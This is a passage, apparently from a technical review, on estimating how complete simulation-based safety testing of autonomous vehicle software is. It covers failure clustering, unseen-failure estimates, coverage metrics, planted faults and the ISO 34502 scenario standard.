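All these counts depend on how the tester groups failures. Kim and colleagues sorted 520 hazardous runs into 156 groups by the type of failure, the state of the vehicles and the software's internal messages, then merged the groups into 15 root causes. Only the number of root causes is an estimate of how many repairs engineers may need.

Clustering algorithms can group failures automatically, but someone has to define the distance between two failures. Take three collisions with a cyclist:

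- A: she starts 20 metres away and rides at 5 metres a second.
- B: she starts 20 metres away and rides at 8 metres a second.
- C: she starts 24 metres away and rides at 5 metres a second.

In these units, the distance from A to B is 3 and from A to C is 4, so an algorithm groups A with B first. If the tester records speed in kilometres an hour, the distance from A to B becomes 10.8, and the algorithm groups A with C first.

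A second problem is that modes are harder to tell apart by distance when scenarios are long. Suppose a failure consists of 96 sensor errors with a standard deviation of 1, and ten of those errors average 1 higher in one mode than in another. Two failures from the same mode are typically 13.9 apart, and two from different modes are 14.2 apart. Distances within one mode already vary by about 1, so the difference between the modes is easy to miss. Comparing what the vehicles did instead of the errors that caused it can help. Wang, Delecki and their colleagues calculate density and coverage from the vehicles' movements in their driving tests.

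The number of distinct scenarios also depends on how different two scenarios must be to count separately. Zeng and colleagues count two valid scenarios as distinct if the dangerous vehicle's path differs by at least 1 metre. They got 0.51 distinct scenarios per traffic scene from one starting sample and 3.38 from twenty. With a threshold of 5 metres, the second number could well be much smaller for the same scenarios.

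Repairing the software is a better test of whether failures belong together. If one change removes every failure in a group, they probably share a cause. Kim and colleagues repaired four of their 15 root causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects. The other 11 groups have not been tested this way.

### Kinds seen only once

Once the failures are in groups, the rare groups give a clue to what is missing. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) uses as a starting point, makes this precise. If $\Phi_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once among $n$ failures, the probability that the next failure is of an unseen kind is about

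$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

With 1,000 failures and four kinds seen once, this is 0.4%.

A related formula predicts how many new kinds a second sample of the same size would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates it with the butterflies that the naturalist Corbet trapped in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Good and Toulmin's formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts:

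$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots = 75$$

So another two years of trapping should yield about 75 new species. A tester could use the same calculation to decide whether doubling the number of simulations is worthwhile.

These estimates assume independent samples from the whole failure distribution, which a guided search doesn't provide. A generator that has lost a mode will keep producing the others until each has appeared more than once, so the estimate will approach zero despite the missing mode.

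The estimate also depends on how the failures are grouped. In the Apollo tests, the rarest root cause appeared twice, so the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero. But if 52 of the 156 smaller groups had each contained a single failure, the estimated chance of finding a new group would have been 52/520, or 10%. Neither estimate would be reliable, because a genetic algorithm produced the failures by repeatedly varying earlier scenarios.

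*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from conditions that a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely. This could be useful for driving, where one example of a failure is rarely enough to find its cause, but the paper is about small sensing devices and includes no tests on cars.

### Failures that the simulator can't produce

A sampler can't find a failure that the scenario's parameters can't express. For example, it can't find a collision with a swerving cyclist if the parameters set only the cyclist's starting position and velocity.

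Scores based on the parameters can't show this gap, and they can also exaggerate how well the tests cover the parameters. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) varied five parameters, such as the speeds of the car and a pedestrian, and divided them into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 ranges. After more than 1,000 runs, it reported 100% coverage because each range had occurred at least once. Nine well-chosen runs would have achieved the same score, since no parameter had more than nine ranges. The ranges allow 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 runs can cover at most 7% of them. The paper also reports testing 87% of the combinations it identified as critical, which is a more useful figure if that list is right.

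Some situations are possible in the simulator but almost never come up in tests. For example, randomly chosen test routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts well (*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025).

A tester with access to the software can check which parts of it ran during testing. Kim and colleagues' tests executed 83.63% of the functions and 63.22% of the decisions in the planning code they considered in scope. At right turns with traffic lights, Apollo is supposed to stop, creep forward and then drive on. The simulated car always moved too fast after stopping, so the software skipped the creeping stage in every test, and no fault in that stage could have appeared. Code coverage exposes such gaps, but it can't show that the software lacks code for a situation. For example, another of the 15 root causes was that Apollo had no way to get past a vehicle that stays parked ahead of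 it near an intersection.

A tester can also plant faults deliberately and see how many the tests find. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) describes an experiment with seven planted faults. A randomly generated map revealed 4.5 of them on average, and a map designed to cover more situations revealed 5.05. Only about 20% of the random maps and 27% of the designed ones revealed all seven. If a test finds 4.5 of 7 planted faults and 9 real ones, the software may contain about 14 real ones in total. This is one of the few methods that measure missed faults directly, but it works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. People plant faults they can imagine, so the estimate is probably too low.

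### What ISO 34502 asks for

ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety tests, groups scenarios by the cause of danger. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, these causes are disturbances to perception, to traffic and to the vehicle's own motion. For highway traffic, the standard combines three road sections, two behaviours of the tested car and four movements of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating) into 24 general scenarios. It doesn't include crash frequencies for them.

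Each general scenario contains many specific ones. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a program that lists the possible cases for one merging example from the standard. The program identified 3,600 collision scenarios but could not finish counting all the scenarios in an hour of computation.

Regulation adds a legal criterion. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) quotes a rule that an automated system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. The manufacturer has to show which collisions those are and how well its tests cover the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. Statistical evidence for this is scarce. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), most studies that estimate failure rates cover particular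 scenarios rather than all of those conditions.

A tester can cover every scenario on a list and still miss a failure within one of them. Kim and colleagues used ISO 34502 to define what another vehicle could do. They combined eight positions around the car with nine manoeuvres and kept the 32 combinations that might interfere with the car's path. But no list of other vehicles' movements includes the change of route that caused the deadlock at the stop sign. Their tests also covered 30 transitions between driving situations that they had extracted from Apollo's code, such as from following a lane to stopping at a sign.
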